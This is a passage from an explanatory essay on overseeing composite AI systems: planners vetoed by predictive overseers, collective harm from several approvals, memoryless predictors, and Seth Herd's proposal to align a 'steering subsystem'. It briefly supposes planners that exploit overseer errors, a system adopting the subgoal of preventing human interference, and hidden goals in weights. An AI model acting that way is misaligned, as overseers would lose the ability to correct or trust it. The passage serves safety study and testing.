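| Approval | Predict harm, without knowing that metal blocks radio | Takes the tunnel |
| Deliveries | Predict harm, knowing that metal blocks radio | Takes the corridor |
| Approval | Predict harm, knowing that metal blocks radio | Takes the corridor |

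In this example, once the overseer predicts harm, the result depends on what the overseer knows and not on the planner's goal. The planner's goal matters more when the robot can act in several steps, as in the annexe example. MONA and accurate prediction therefore work well together, because MONA removes a reason for the planner to set up the overseer's mistakes and accurate prediction makes those mistakes less frequent.

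Overseers that each predict accurately can still jointly allow harm. Suppose a building has two fire exits, and two robots, each with its own overseer, want to park in front of different ones. Each overseer correctly predicts that if only its own robot parks, people can still leave by the other exit. If both overseers approve, nobody can get out, even if neither robot has a harmful goal. Bengio and colleagues limit their safety case to a single predictor and leave open whether its guarantees hold when several interact.

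A single overseer can make the same mistake over time if it judges every proposal separately. It might let a robot block one exit in the morning and the other in the afternoon. The predictor in LawZero's design keeps no memory between questions. This makes it harder for the predictor to pursue a plan of its own, but it also means the surrounding code has to include earlier approvals in each new question. Otherwise the predictor can't take them into account.

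Engineers could instead ask the overseer to predict the harm from everything the robots are likely to do, including the new proposal. This is harder to predict, because it depends on how the planners will respond to each verdict, but it is closer to what the owner wants to know. The result that parts can form a collective agent with a goal that none of them has is another reason to test the robots together, even after testing each part.

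### Aligning only the part that steers

Seth Herd, who has a background in computational neuroscience, suggests concentrating on the part of a system that directs the rest, which he calls a steering subsystem. If a language model supplies general knowledge and a smaller component decides what to use it for, aligning that component may be simpler than aligning everything the model could do.

Herd distinguishes three kinds of steering. In the weakest, a critic helps train a planner but plays no part in its later choices, so the planner acts mostly from habit. In a stronger kind, the system predicts the results of several actions and uses a critic to choose among them, as the game-playing program AlphaZero does. In the third, the system sets itself an explicit goal and divides it into smaller ones. For example, someone who wants to open a shop might first decide to find premises and then to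 visit an estate agent. Herd warns that such a system could also adopt the smaller goal of preventing human interference.

For agents built from language models, Herd would write the main goal in ordinary language and make accepting human correction part of it. Paulson's robot could be told, "Deliver parcels, and always let people switch you off." Engineers can read this instruction and change it without retraining the planner. For systems that learn by trial and error, Herd favours researcher Steven Byrnes's plan to adjust the critic directly. Engineers would get the system to think about something they want it to value, such as human flourishing, and then make the critic give that thought a high value.

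The approach has an advantage for a composite system because its designers already know where the instructions enter. But in the usual arrangement the overseer can only reject proposals, so it isn't a steering subsystem, and giving it a good goal would not change what the planner searches for. Engineers who follow Herd's suggestion should therefore start with the planner's instruction or critic and treat the veto as protection in case the planner doesn't follow them.

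Herd himself expects only a rough match with human values, and doubts that this would be enough for a system far more capable than people. He also isn't sure the match would last as the system kept learning. Finding the right part to align is also difficult. Herd accepts that a network trained by trial and error might learn to imitate a steering subsystem that nobody designed. The planner's written instruction could then be harmless while something in its weights directed it towards another goal.

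Engineers can test whether the instruction steers the planner by changing it and checking whether the planner's proposals change too. If they tell the planner to keep the robot in its charging bay for the day and it keeps proposing routes to the parcel, the instruction isn't steering it. A planner that passes this check may still have learned to follow instructions only in situations like those in training, so engineers should repeat the check in unfamiliar buildings and with goals that conflict with deliveries.
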